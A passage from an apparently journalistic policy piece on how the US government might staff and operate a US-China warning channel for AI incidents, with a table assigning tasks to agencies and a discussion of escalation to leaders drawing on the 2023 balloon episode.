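| Task | Skill needed | Agencies best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a company's report | Experience of testing advanced models | Commerce, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
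| Establish what the system did | Computer forensics | Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency |
| Judge whether China might see an attack | Knowledge of Chinese forces and of past crises | State, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies |
| Send and confirm the warning | Round-the-clock staff, translators, tested links | State's risk reduction center, the Pentagon |
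| Decide what to disclose | Authority over several agencies | The White House |

Treasury would be important if an incident hit banks or payment systems, but it is not the obvious agency for any of these tasks. That need not be a problem, because the people who negotiate a channel seldom operate it. Bessent could have the State Department's risk reduction center run it, since the center already has a link with Russia for cyber incidents. The center may have little experience with China, though, because Beijing had not accepted the American offer on missile test notices when Stewart described it in 2024.

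A channel also needs a rule for passing urgent warnings from its operators to the two countries' leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that a warning about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. The Pentagon's experience shows why the two sides should agree on this in advance. The Pentagon has had a telephone link to China's defense ministry since 2008, but the Chinese minister declined to take the defense secretary's call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.
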